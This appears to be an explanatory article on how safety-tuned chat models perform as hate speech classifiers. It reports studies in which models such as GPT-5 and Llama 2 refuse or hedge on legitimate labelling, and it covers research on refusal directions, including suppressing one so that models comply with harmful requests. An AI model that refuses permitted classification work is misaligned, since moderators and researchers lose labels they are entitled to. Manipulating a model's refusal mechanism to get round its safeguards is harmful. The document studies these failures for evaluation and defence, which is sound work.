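# Can safety-tuned language models classify hate speech without refusing or hedging?

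## Using a chat model as a hate speech classifier

Hate speech detection means deciding whether a text attacks people because of a group they belong to. Until the early 2020s, the usual tool was a purpose-built classifier, trained on thousands of hand-labelled posts, that could output only a label or a score. A chat model such as ChatGPT can do the same job without that special training. A user sends it a definition of hate speech and a post, and the model writes back whether the post fits the definition.

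Unlike a purpose-built classifier, a chat model can decline to label a post. Its developer has usually trained it to decline or soften replies that touch on harmful material, including hate speech. When asked to label a post, it may therefore refuse, giving no usable label, or hedge, giving an answer that never commits to one. The same training may also lead to over-flagging, in which the model labels harmless posts hateful, often because they mention a sensitive group.

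Social media platforms use hate speech classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to label collections of text too large for people to read. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement within a few years, while people would still make the riskiest decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models, the technology behind chat models. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that these models had already replaced half of all human review requests.

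Meta says that its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Neither account separates hate speech from other violations. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened a research project on the use of LLMs in moderation and asked the public, among other things, how to test and audit such systems.

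### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech has no agreed definition. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a widely used set of test posts, defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads requires a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, and uses a different list of characteristics. The policy includes caste and serious disease, counts age only alongside another characteristic, and protects migrants only from the most severe attacks. A mild insult against immigrants can therefore be hate speech under *HateCheck*'s definition but not under Meta's.

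Both definitions exclude much abuse. "You make me sick", said to one person for no group-related reason, is hostile but not hate speech. Most attacks on political targets are also excluded. "Death to all capitalists" is a non-hateful case in HateCheck because capitalists are not a protected group, and Meta's list omits political affiliation. Other definitions are looser. A 2019 definition from Basile and colleagues, which *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) includes alongside others, covers communication that disparages people for traits such as race and religion, "or other characteristics". That last phrase could cover almost any group.

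International law is much narrower. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This wording does not cover contempt for women or disabled people. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, judged that Facebook's first hate speech rule, which covered "singling out" people by identity, set a significantly lower threshold for prohibiting speech than the treaty does. Even a single company can apply two standards. The advertising version of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* bans slurs in all contexts, even those where the general policy allows them.

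When a chat model appears to misclassify a post, it may be using a different definition of hate speech from the tester's. Detection ability, or how well a model separates hateful from non-hateful posts, is therefore meaningful only relative to a definition the tester has stated.

### Hateful posts and their harmless lookalikes

Explicit hate, such as "I hate immigrants" or a slur aimed at a stranger, is easy to classify. Implicit hate conveys the same hostility without slurs or open insults. For example, writing that a group "belong in a zoo" calls its members animals without using an offensive word. Other posts depend on sarcasm, stereotypes or coded phrases that only some readers recognise. Research has neglected implicit hate. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which only 30.4 percent fully addressed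 it.

Counterspeech, or speech that opposes hate, causes the opposite difficulty because it often has to repeat a hateful phrase to reject it. Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them: "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) applies this distinction to hateful or misinforming statements, each paired with a reply opposing it. Human experts wrote the replies to hate. In one pair, the first writer asserts that Jews are born greedy, and the second replies that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes and has nothing to do with Jews' actual finances. Both texts contain the same key words, and people writing online often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention, so a classifier has to detect a mention from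 the rest of the sentence.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, mistook 20 percent of the counterspeech against hate for genuine use of the hateful language, and labelled 8.9 percent of the counterspeech as hate speech. It mislabelled replies more often when it had confused use with mention. Across hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of those replies, against 4.5 percent of the others. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its error rates are out of date, but the paired design can be used on any model.

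Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. Members of a targeted group sometimes adopt a slur as a friendly or proud name for themselves, as many gay people have done with "queer". Whether the word is an insult then depends on who is speaking and to whom, which a classifier may be unable to determine from the text of a post alone.

### HateCheck

A single accuracy score on a set of tweets doesn't show which kinds of post a model misclassifies. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to identify these errors through functional testing, a method from software engineering that uses many small sets of cases, each checking one ability. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a detector that should label "I hate women" hateful and "I hate pizza" non-hateful.

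To choose the abilities, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote abuse to call it out. The team kept 29 of 59 candidate abilities. Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, including threats, slurs, implicit derogation, hate phrased as a question and misspellings such as "I haet" that might slip past a filter. The other eleven contain contrastive non-hate, harmless posts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants", so a model that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong. There are separate tests for counterspeech, reclaimed slurs, negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") and abuse of objects or unprotected groups.

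Most of the cases came from templates with a blank for the group's name, so seven groups have equal coverage. Five trained annotators labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with a case's intended label, the team dropped that case and all others made from the same template. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not.

These choices make the labels clear but limit what the test covers. The posts average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation, and the team left out humour because its interviewees could not agree on when a joke is hateful. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The original is in English only. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them.

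The first HateCheck results, from the winter of 2020–21, predate chat models. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly labelled 89.5 percent of the hateful posts but only 48.2 percent of the harmless ones, and 15.6 percent of those that quote hate to denounce it. Some newer systems still mislabel most of this quoted counterspeech. In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Dragomir (2026) tested two small chat models on HateCheck under seven definitions of hate speech. One of them, LLaMA 3-8B-Instruct, correctly labelled at most 34 percent of the quoted counterspeech under any definition. Both models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the result is a reason for caution about cheap models that people run on their own machines, but little evidence about the largest ones.

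### Instruction tuning and safety tuning

A language model's first and longest round of training teaches it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Large Language Model Alignment* that this objective need not agree with human values. This training also doesn't make the model answer questions. Given "Is this post hateful?", a model at this stage might produce a second question, as though it were continuing a survey form.

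In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on requests written in ordinary language, paired with good replies, and often on ratings of which of two replies is better. The resulting instruction-tuned model will usually answer with one word when asked for one.

Safety tuning applies much the same methods to requests that the developer considers harmful. The model earns good ratings for declining these requests or softening its answers. Shen and colleagues note that without safety tuning, a model may respond to any prompt regardless of content, including a request to write racist abuse. But a request to label a hateful post has to contain the post, so it looks like the requests that the model has learned to decline, even though it only asks for a judgement on the abuse.

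### From post to label

One example post, built from a HateCheck template, reads, "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." Its correct label is non-hateful. Getting from the post to that label takes four steps.

The first is the prompt, the full text sent to the model. A good prompt contains a definition of hate speech, the post and the permitted answers. Dragomir used one template for every run and changed only the definition. Without a definition, the model relies on whatever notion of hate speech it learned in training, and it may give a wrong label for reasons unrelated to safety tuning. The process can also end here with a service-level block, in which a separate filter run by the provider rejects the prompt before the model produces any output.

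The model may then output the correct label, the single word "non-hateful". It may instead refuse, apologizing that it can't assist with content that demeans immigrants, or hedge, remarking that the post touches on a sensitive subject and that readers may differ. It may also give the wrong label, "hateful", in the correct format, because it has mistaken the quotation for the writer's own opinion.

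Parsing, the third step, turns the output into one of the permitted labels, usually with a few lines of code. Careless code can assign the wrong label to a correct answer, for example when a rule that searches for "hateful" matches "non-hateful". Gligorić and colleagues avoided most of these errors by asking for A or B and cutting the output off after one token, which is a word or fragment of a word. This limit excludes caveats, but a response that begins with an apology will be cut to "I" or "Sorry".

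The last step records the label, which a platform acts on or a researcher counts, but not how the label was produced. If the model refused and the code treats every unreadable reply as non-hateful, the example post receives the correct label by accident. A real threat that the model refused to classify would also be labeled non-hateful.

### Counting the errors

Comparing the final labels with the correct ones gives four counts. These come from Dragomir's run of the other small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, with a definition based on Reddit's policy:

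| | Model's label: hateful | Model's label: non-hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,474 | 89 | 2,563 |
| Non-hateful posts | 330 | 835 | 1,165 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model labelled correctly, (2,474 + 835) / 3,728, or 88.8 percent. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model caught, 2,474 / 2,563, or 96.5 percent. Precision is the share of posts labelled hateful that were hateful, 2,474 / 2,804, or 88.2 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model labelled hateful, 330 / 1,165, or 28.3 percent, and it is the most direct measure of over-flagging.

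Accuracy on HateCheck can make a model look better than it is, because 68.8 percent of the posts are hateful and a program that answered "hateful" every time would get that score. Precision also depends heavily on the mix of posts. In one well-known collection of about 100,000 tweets, 5 percent were hateful. At that share, a model with the recall and false positive rate above would catch about 483 of the 500 hateful posts in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 2,690 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to about 15 percent. Precision on real tweets would be higher than this, since HateCheck's harmless posts are designed to mislead classifiers and most harmless tweets are not.

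The definition in the prompt also affects these numbers. When Dragomir replaced the Reddit-based definition with one based on Croatian criminal law, which concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, Qwen's missed hateful posts rose from 89 to 469. Dragomir interprets this as the model becoming conservative. But the correct labels did not change with the definition, so Qwen may have classified some of those 469 posts correctly under the narrower law. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA had its fewest misses (53) and most false alarms (544) with the same definition.

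A table like this one has no cell for posts the model refused to classify, so whoever makes it must either leave those posts out or assign them a label the model never gave.

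## Why a model may refuse to label hateful text

A prompt asking a model to label a post has to include the post, so it can share most of its words with a request to write hate speech. A definition of hate speech in the prompt adds to the overlap, since it often lists protected groups and ways of attacking them. If safety tuning has taught a model to react to such language rather than to what the user wants done with it, the model may refuse to label the post.

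### Similar text, different instructions

Whether a model refuses depends on the task as well as the text. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) placed harmless, alarming and openly harmful texts inside twelve different tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, refused 27.7 percent of requests to label a text as positive, negative or neutral, but only 1.6 percent of requests to tag each word's part of speech. These were all false refusals, since both tasks are legitimate whatever the text contains. The comparison is rough because there were only 47 sentiment prompts and the tasks did not all use the same texts.

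Hate speech classification is much closer to the sentiment task, since the model has to read for meaning and pick from a short list of answers. The short list doesn't seem to prevent refusals. The same model refused about a quarter of requests to give a few keywords for a passage, even though keywords leave just as little room for harmful output.

A model given a hateful post without a task tends to reply as if the post were addressed to it. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2024) sent hateful posts to seven models without instructions. Annotators sorted 1,600 replies into six types, including counterspeech, further hate speech and "stop", which covered explicit refusals and error messages. On posts from one collection, 96 percent of GPT-3.5's replies were counterspeech, 80 percent of LLaMA 2's were hate speech and 81 percent of Gemini Pro's were stops.

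These models are now obsolete, and the annotators only saw replies to posts that had led at least one model to produce what appeared to be hate speech, so the percentages don't show how current models behave. But none of the six types of reply is a label. A labelling prompt therefore has to make clear that the model's task is to judge the post, or the model may argue with it instead.

### How a refusal reaches the developer

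A refusal written by the model looks different from a service-level block to a developer using an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts to the model and receive replies. The filter that triggers the block is often a classifier.

| What the developer's code receives | Usual source |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text that declines the task | The model |
| A separate refusal item (OpenAI) | The model |
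| A successful response with the stop reason "refusal", possibly with no text (Anthropic) | A separate safety classifier |
| An error saying that a safety filter blocked the request | The provider's filter |
| An empty reply with the stop reason "end_turn" (Anthropic) | The model, which ended its turn without writing anything |

Refusals written as ordinary text are the hardest to detect automatically. Researchers used to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but newer models seldom use them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and studied how they worded their refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals. Those released in early 2026 did so in 4 percent or fewer, so code that looks for apologies would miss nearly all of their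 refusals.

In OpenAI's Java library, *Class ResponseOutputRefusal* defines an item, separate from ordinary output text, that holds the model's explanation for refusing. A program that reads only the ordinary text could record a blank even when the response includes an explanation.

Anthropic attaches a stop reason to every reply, a short code for why the output ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says "end_turn" means Claude finished naturally, so a refusal Claude writes in its own words would normally carry that code. The code "refusal" means a safety classifier intervened. That response arrives with HTTP status 200 (success), so software that checks only for errors will not detect the block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models with such classifiers.

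Anthropic's sample response contains no text and no output tokens, and a separate field gives the policy category, here "cyber". A classifier can also stop a reply after it has begun. When a reply is sent piece by piece, the stop reason comes at the end of the stream, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so a program that acts on the first words may use part of a reply that the classifier later stopped.

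An empty reply doesn't always mean the request was blocked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes returns no text with the code "end_turn", typically after using an external tool. When a request is blocked, Anthropic recommends sending it to another Claude model, which can usually answer it. This makes sense for a product, but in a test, the final score will combine results from two models if the developer sets up automatic retries and doesn't record which model answered.

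Recent models sometimes fail to complete labelling tasks for safety reasons. In a study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused to classify 0.5 percent of the replies. Maskey and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check 270 classifications, and some of the checks failed "because of safety", though they do not specify whether the model or a filter was responsible. Both tasks involved judging text that could include harmful material, though neither was hate speech detection.

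### The refusal direction

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out what happens inside it when it refuses. The model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space as an arrow from one point towards another.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an arrow that controls refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded its activations just after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to start its reply. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

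*refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions*

This gave one candidate for each layer and token position. The team tested the candidates on new instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal most strongly while changing the model's other behaviour least.

A difference between two averages could be a by-product of refusal, so the team also changed the activations to test whether the direction causes refusal. When they added the direction while a model processed 100 harmless instructions, the model began to refuse them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made models comply with harmful requests. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers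 that a model learns in training.

All 13 date from 2024 or earlier, and later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, one of them about hate speech. Other sets included requests that a model lacked the information or ability to fulfil. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context.

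*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction. "I can't tell whether this is hateful" and "I won't discuss this" may therefore be more alike inside a model than their wording suggests.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In the method that Arditi and colleagues used, the difference between the averages could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

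Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting after the user's words.

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so the wrongly refused requests lay with the other refusals. The model had apparently represented these requests as harmless and still refused them.

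Grouping alone does not prove that the model uses the two signals differently. Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, the researchers added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answered "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. The researchers concluded that only the harmfulness direction had changed the model's judgement.

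This test has a weakness that matters for yes/no classification. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, but people also use it to refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether answering "No" counts as a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction may just make refusal words, including "No", more likely. The researcher added that without the two fixed answers, the model sometimes refused instead of answering the question.

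If that is right, a model inclined to refuse could answer "No" to "Is this post hateful?", and the developer would record the refusal as a non-hateful label. Zhao and colleagues did not test hate speech classification, so this is only a possibility. A developer can check by reversing the question, so that "No" means hateful, and seeing whether the labels reverse too.

*HARC* (2026) also reports this separation in five model families, although the two directions are clearly distinct only in certain layers.

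### Recognising hate without reporting it

If a model detects harmfulness separately from deciding whether to refuse, it could correctly recognise a post as hateful and still refuse to label it. A refusal would then be no evidence that the model is bad at detecting hate speech, and a different prompt or output format might produce the correct label. If instead the model cannot distinguish hate speech from counterspeech, getting it to answer more often will only produce more wrong labels.

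The number of refusals cannot show which of these is happening. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about harmful requests disguised in codes, where a model may fail to recognise the harm, or may recognise it but fail to act on it. The first problem calls for better training data, and the second for changing how the model uses what it already represents.

However, Zhao and colleagues studied whether a request is harmful, whereas a hate speech classifier has to decide whether a post inside a harmless request is hateful. A model could represent the request as harmless and still misread the post. Their results make it plausible that a model can recognise hate without reporting it, but they don't show how often this happens.

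The experiments by Maskey and colleagues are closer to hate speech labelling because they put alarming text inside legitimate tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly refused requests had activations similar to those of answered requests for the same task and far from those of harmful requests. This fits the idea that the model does not misclassify the task as harmful. The result fits less well with Zhao and colleagues' other finding, that the activations of refused requests group together by the end of the prompt. One possible reason is that Maskey and colleagues gave each task its own fixed wording, which strongly affects where its activations lie.

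Maskey and colleagues also found that false refusals varied more from task to task than correct refusals did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction captured 79.7 percent of the set of directions for correct refusals but only 46.9 percent of the set for false ones. The gap was only 4.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6.2 in Gemma-3-4B, the other two models they tested. A low rate of false refusals on translation or general questions is therefore weak evidence about labelling, at least for some models, so labelling needs to be tested separately.

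### How training examples cause false refusals

Developers can reduce false refusals by changing the data used in safety tuning. In this data, the response to a harmful request usually begins with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the results of training the same base models on different versions of these responses. Each training set contained 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and only the form of the responses to the harmful requests changed.

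The models were then tested on harmless questions that sound dangerous, including those in a test set called XSTest. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of the XSTest questions after training on the full responses, and 71 percent after training on the rationales alone. Training on rationales that named the specific problem with each request raised this to 80 percent. Safety declined only slightly. On two sets of harmful requests, the model trained on full responses complied with 2 percent of each, and the model trained on rationales alone complied with 2 percent of one set and 6 percent of the other.

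Kim and Kim attribute the difference to a shortcut. When every response to a harmful request starts with the same stock refusal, a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word, regardless of what the user is asking. In one experiment, they used the stock refusal only for training requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88 percent when no response had a stock refusal. When they chose other words, the model answered 88 to 90 percent of the harmless questions containing "shoot".

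The effect was sometimes less specific. The share of harmless questions about money that the model answered fell from 60 percent to about 40 percent whichever word the researchers chose. The effect also did not depend entirely on the language of refusal. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44 percent of the XSTest questions. A repeated opening of any kind seems to encourage the shortcut. Varying the wording of the refusals raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 39 to 55 percent.

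The same shortcut could explain refusals to label hate speech. If a developer pairs every training prompt that contains a slur or an insult to a minority with the same apology, a model may learn to apologise whenever it sees one, even in a post it is supposed to label. Kim and Kim did not test this, and they worked with small models and far less data than a commercial developer would use. Still, their results suggest that false refusals are partly an accident of how developers write training examples rather than a necessary result of making models safe.

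### When a refusal is intended

Whether a refusal is an error depends on what the developer wanted the model to do. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Under the first version, from May 2024, models should never refuse to transform or analyse content that the user has supplied. Versions from 2025 allow a model to analyse or directly transform hateful text that a user provides, but not to generate hateful content about protected groups itself. Refusing to label a post is therefore a mistake under these rules. OpenAI revises the document regularly, so the current version may differ.

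Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists treating a request as harmful because of its superficial features as one way Claude can be too cautious. Refusing to label counterspeech because it quotes an insult is an example. Anthropic has also published a developer guide to moderating content with Claude that includes hate among its example categories, so the company expects Claude to be used to classify hateful posts. According to the guide, Claude may flag especially dangerous content regardless of the prompt's instructions, so its labels could differ from a platform's own definition.

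Requests to transform hateful text are less clear-cut. Translating a post for a moderator adds no hostility to it, but making it more persuasive does. Maskey and colleagues make a similar distinction in their experiments, counting a refusal to translate or analyse a text as false but a refusal to rewrite a call for violence "persuasively" as correct. A developer who asks for a label and, in the same prompt, for a subtler version of the post to use as test data may therefore get a refusal that the model's maker intended, and lose the label too.

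The wording of a refusal rarely shows whether the refusal was intended. In the study by Li and colleagues, only 6 percent of refusals cited the model's own rules or policies, while 70 percent gave an ethical reason and 23 percent gave no reason. A service-level block from Anthropic names a policy category, but this shows only which rule the classifier applied, and it may have applied that rule wrongly.

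## How often models refuse, and on which posts

Published refusal rates for hateful text range from zero to more than 80 percent, largely because the studies use different tasks. Some researchers ask a model to label a post, some ask it to rewrite the post, and others send only the post and record the reply. Only the labelling studies test models as hate speech classifiers, and few of them report refusals.

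### GPT-5 and posts with images

The most detailed count of refusals by recent models comes from Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*. Every post in their benchmark, H-VLI (Hate via Vision-Language Interplay), pairs a text with an image. The test set has 1,178 posts, 462 of them hateful. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert safety classifier, defined hate speech and asked for a label.

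GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, refused to classify 261 posts (22.16 percent) when it had to choose between "not hateful" and five kinds of hate, and 259 when it only had to say whether a post was hateful.

GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nothing on either task, and three Qwen models from Alibaba refused between four and eight posts. GPT-5's rate therefore isn't representative of OpenAI's models, or even of the GPT-5 family. Similarly, one model's lack of refusals doesn't mean that related models won't refuse. GPT-4o refused no H-VLI posts, but its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, refused 144 of 487 memes in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025).

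Sun and colleagues ran each test once, and their counts may include blocks by the service as well as refusals the model wrote. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the 22 percent figure applies to one model at one time. The pattern of refusals across kinds of post is more informative than that figure.

### Which posts GPT-5 refused

Each H-VLI post has three labels, which can differ: one for the text alone, one for the image alone and one for the two together. In one post, a user shares a transphobic meme with a caption condemning it as violence, so the image is hateful but the post is not. In another, a caption about weeds among white roses is harmless by itself, but paired with a photo of people, it likens non-white people to weeds.

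The table gives GPT-5's refusals for each combination on the six-label task. The totals leave out six posts, which changes the percentages only slightly.

| Text alone | Image alone | Whole post | Refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Not hateful | 1 of 361 | 0.3% |
| Harmless | Hateful | Not hateful | 18 of 169 | 11% |
| Hateful | Harmless | Not hateful | 46 of 119 | 39% |
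| Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | 44 of 66 | 67% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Hateful | 34 of 99 | 34% |
| Harmless | Hateful | Hateful | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Hateful | Harmless | Hateful | 35 of 126 | 28% |
| Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 79 of 192 | 41% |

GPT-5 refused about 33 percent of the hateful posts and about 31 percent of the non-hateful posts that contained a hateful text, a hateful image or both. A refusal therefore strongly suggested that a post contained something sensitive, but was a poor sign that the post was hateful. GPT-5 refused most often on non-hateful posts whose text and image each looked hateful alone. One of these complains about Black people who let their white friends use a racial slur, and spells out the slur.

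GPT-5 refused 41 percent of posts with hateful text, but only 11 percent of those in which the image alone was hateful. This suggests that removing the images would not stop the refusals, although Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on the text alone.

They attribute the refusals to sensitive keywords and imagery. That explanation fits most of the table, but not the 34 refused posts in which neither the text nor the image was hateful alone. The counts can't show whether GPT-5 worked out the implied insult in these posts and then declined to report it, or reacted to a stereotype about a group without working out what the post meant.

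Difficult posts make up a much larger share of H-VLI than of an ordinary feed. If 95 percent of the posts in a feed were harmless throughout and the rest resembled the other H-VLI posts, GPT-5 would refuse only about 2 percent of the feed at the rates above, but almost a third of the posts that a moderator most needs labelled.

### A staged debate that reduces refusals

Sun and colleagues also tested ARCADE (Asymmetric Reasoning via Courtroom Agent Debate), a method in which a Prosecutor and a Defender argue about a post before a Judge labels it. Qwen3-VL-Plus plays the Prosecutor and the Defender, and the model under test is the Judge.

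The Prosecutor starts by scanning the post for explicit hate. If it finds any, it makes an accusation, the Defender replies once, and the Judge decides. If it finds none, it searches again for implied hate, such as metaphors and stereotypes. A post that still raises no suspicion gets the label "not hateful" without going to the Judge. Otherwise the two sides argue for up to three rounds, and the Judge reads their arguments along with the post.

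With GPT-5 as the Judge, refusals on the six-label task fell from 261 to 77 (6.54 percent). They fell from 108 to 24 on non-hateful posts with hateful elements, and from 152 to 52 on hateful posts.

Sun and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in refusals. The Defender may give GPT-5 a harmless reading of the post to rely on, and weighing arguments may look less like producing hate speech than analysing the post directly does. They did not test either explanation separately, and ARCADE also changes the length and wording of the prompt. Early dismissals can't account for the drop, because the 174 posts the Prosecutor dismissed were all harmless throughout, and GPT-5 had refused only one post of that kind to begin with.

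With ARCADE, the five models that had previously answered every post each had six refusals, or 0.51 percent. The likely cause is that Qwen3-VL-Plus's provider rejected six posts before the debate could begin, so the Judges had no debate to evaluate. A system that passes posts through several models can fail if any one of them refuses. ARCADE did improve the labels, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes/no task from 76.4 to 85.0 percent.

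### Labelling text alone

*Please note that I'm just an AI* (Dönmez, Vu and Falenska, 2024) is the broadest comparison of invalid replies to text-only prompts, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It used three versions of a prompt to ask sixteen models whether posts were offensive. Of the posts, 4,347 came from a hate speech collection and 182 from a set of microaggressions, which express bias more subtly.

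Many replies contained no usable label. Some models labeled a post offensive and then not offensive. Others refused, repeated the post or the prompt, or responded that the post was only hypothetical. A few replies continued the post as if the model had written it.

The type of failure depended heavily on the model. The Dolly models often gave both labels. Llama 2 13B refused about 48 percent of posts on average, ranging from 34 to 63 percent depending on the prompt. It also repeated its input in about 10 percent of replies. Counting all failures, it gave no valid label for nearly 80 percent of posts. It failed more often on posts with profanity, but the smaller and larger Llama 2 models refused only a few posts. Falcon-40B refused about 5 percent on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave one invalid reply each.

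Newer models have replaced all sixteen, so these rates don't show how current models perform. But the contrast within the Llama 2 family resembles the later one between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In both families, testing one model would have given the wrong impression of another.

Very few studies report refusal rates on text-only hate speech labelling for models released in 2026. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes the closest large test, which covers toxicity, a broader category that includes rude comments aimed at no particular group. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million news comments by choosing a lettered option. The researchers lost at most one of 278,684 conversation threads to failed requests and empty comments combined, so Haiku must have given a usable label almost every time.

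Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a smaller sample of 13,665 threads. In 198 of them, or 1.4 percent, at least one answer lacked an option letter. The share of individual answers without a letter was probably much lower, because most threads contain several comments and Sonnet labelled each reply twice, with and without the comment it responded to. A missing letter could mean a refusal, a hedge or a formatting mistake. In the affected threads, 9 percent of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5 percent in the rest.

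These results are encouraging, but crowd workers rated only 7.6 percent of the news comments in the full collection toxic. A set full of slurs and threats might produce more refusals.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used more hateful material but a model from 2025. GPT-5-mini labelled machine-written texts about 34 identity groups as "hate", "non-hate" or "not applicable". In a set of about 7,800 texts, 29 of its answers (roughly 0.4 percent) did not exactly match one of these labels. In a newer set, 124 answers did not match. An author labelled those 124 texts by hand and found 70 of them hateful, a larger share than in the whole set, so the content may have contributed to the failures.

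In the same study, the results were very different when a model had to write the text. GPT-5-nano replied "not applicable" to 83 percent of requests for statements about identity groups (1,521 of 1,836). Half of the underlying prompts asked for negative statements, and some versions added instructions meant to defeat the model's safety training. The comparison with GPT-5-mini is not exact because the models differ, but the gap is far too large to use one figure as an estimate of the other.

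A provider's safety layer can still interrupt labelling. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether other models had complied with harmful requests. Anthropic's safety layer blocked 34 of 800 judgements (4.25 percent), and a person had to make them instead. This was a labelling task, but it covered harmful requests and the replies to them rather than hate speech.

Researchers who test newer models on hate speech usually report how accurate the labels are. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for example, gives GPT-5.1's precision and recall in several languages. Neither metric measures how many posts a model refused to label.

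### Rewriting hateful text

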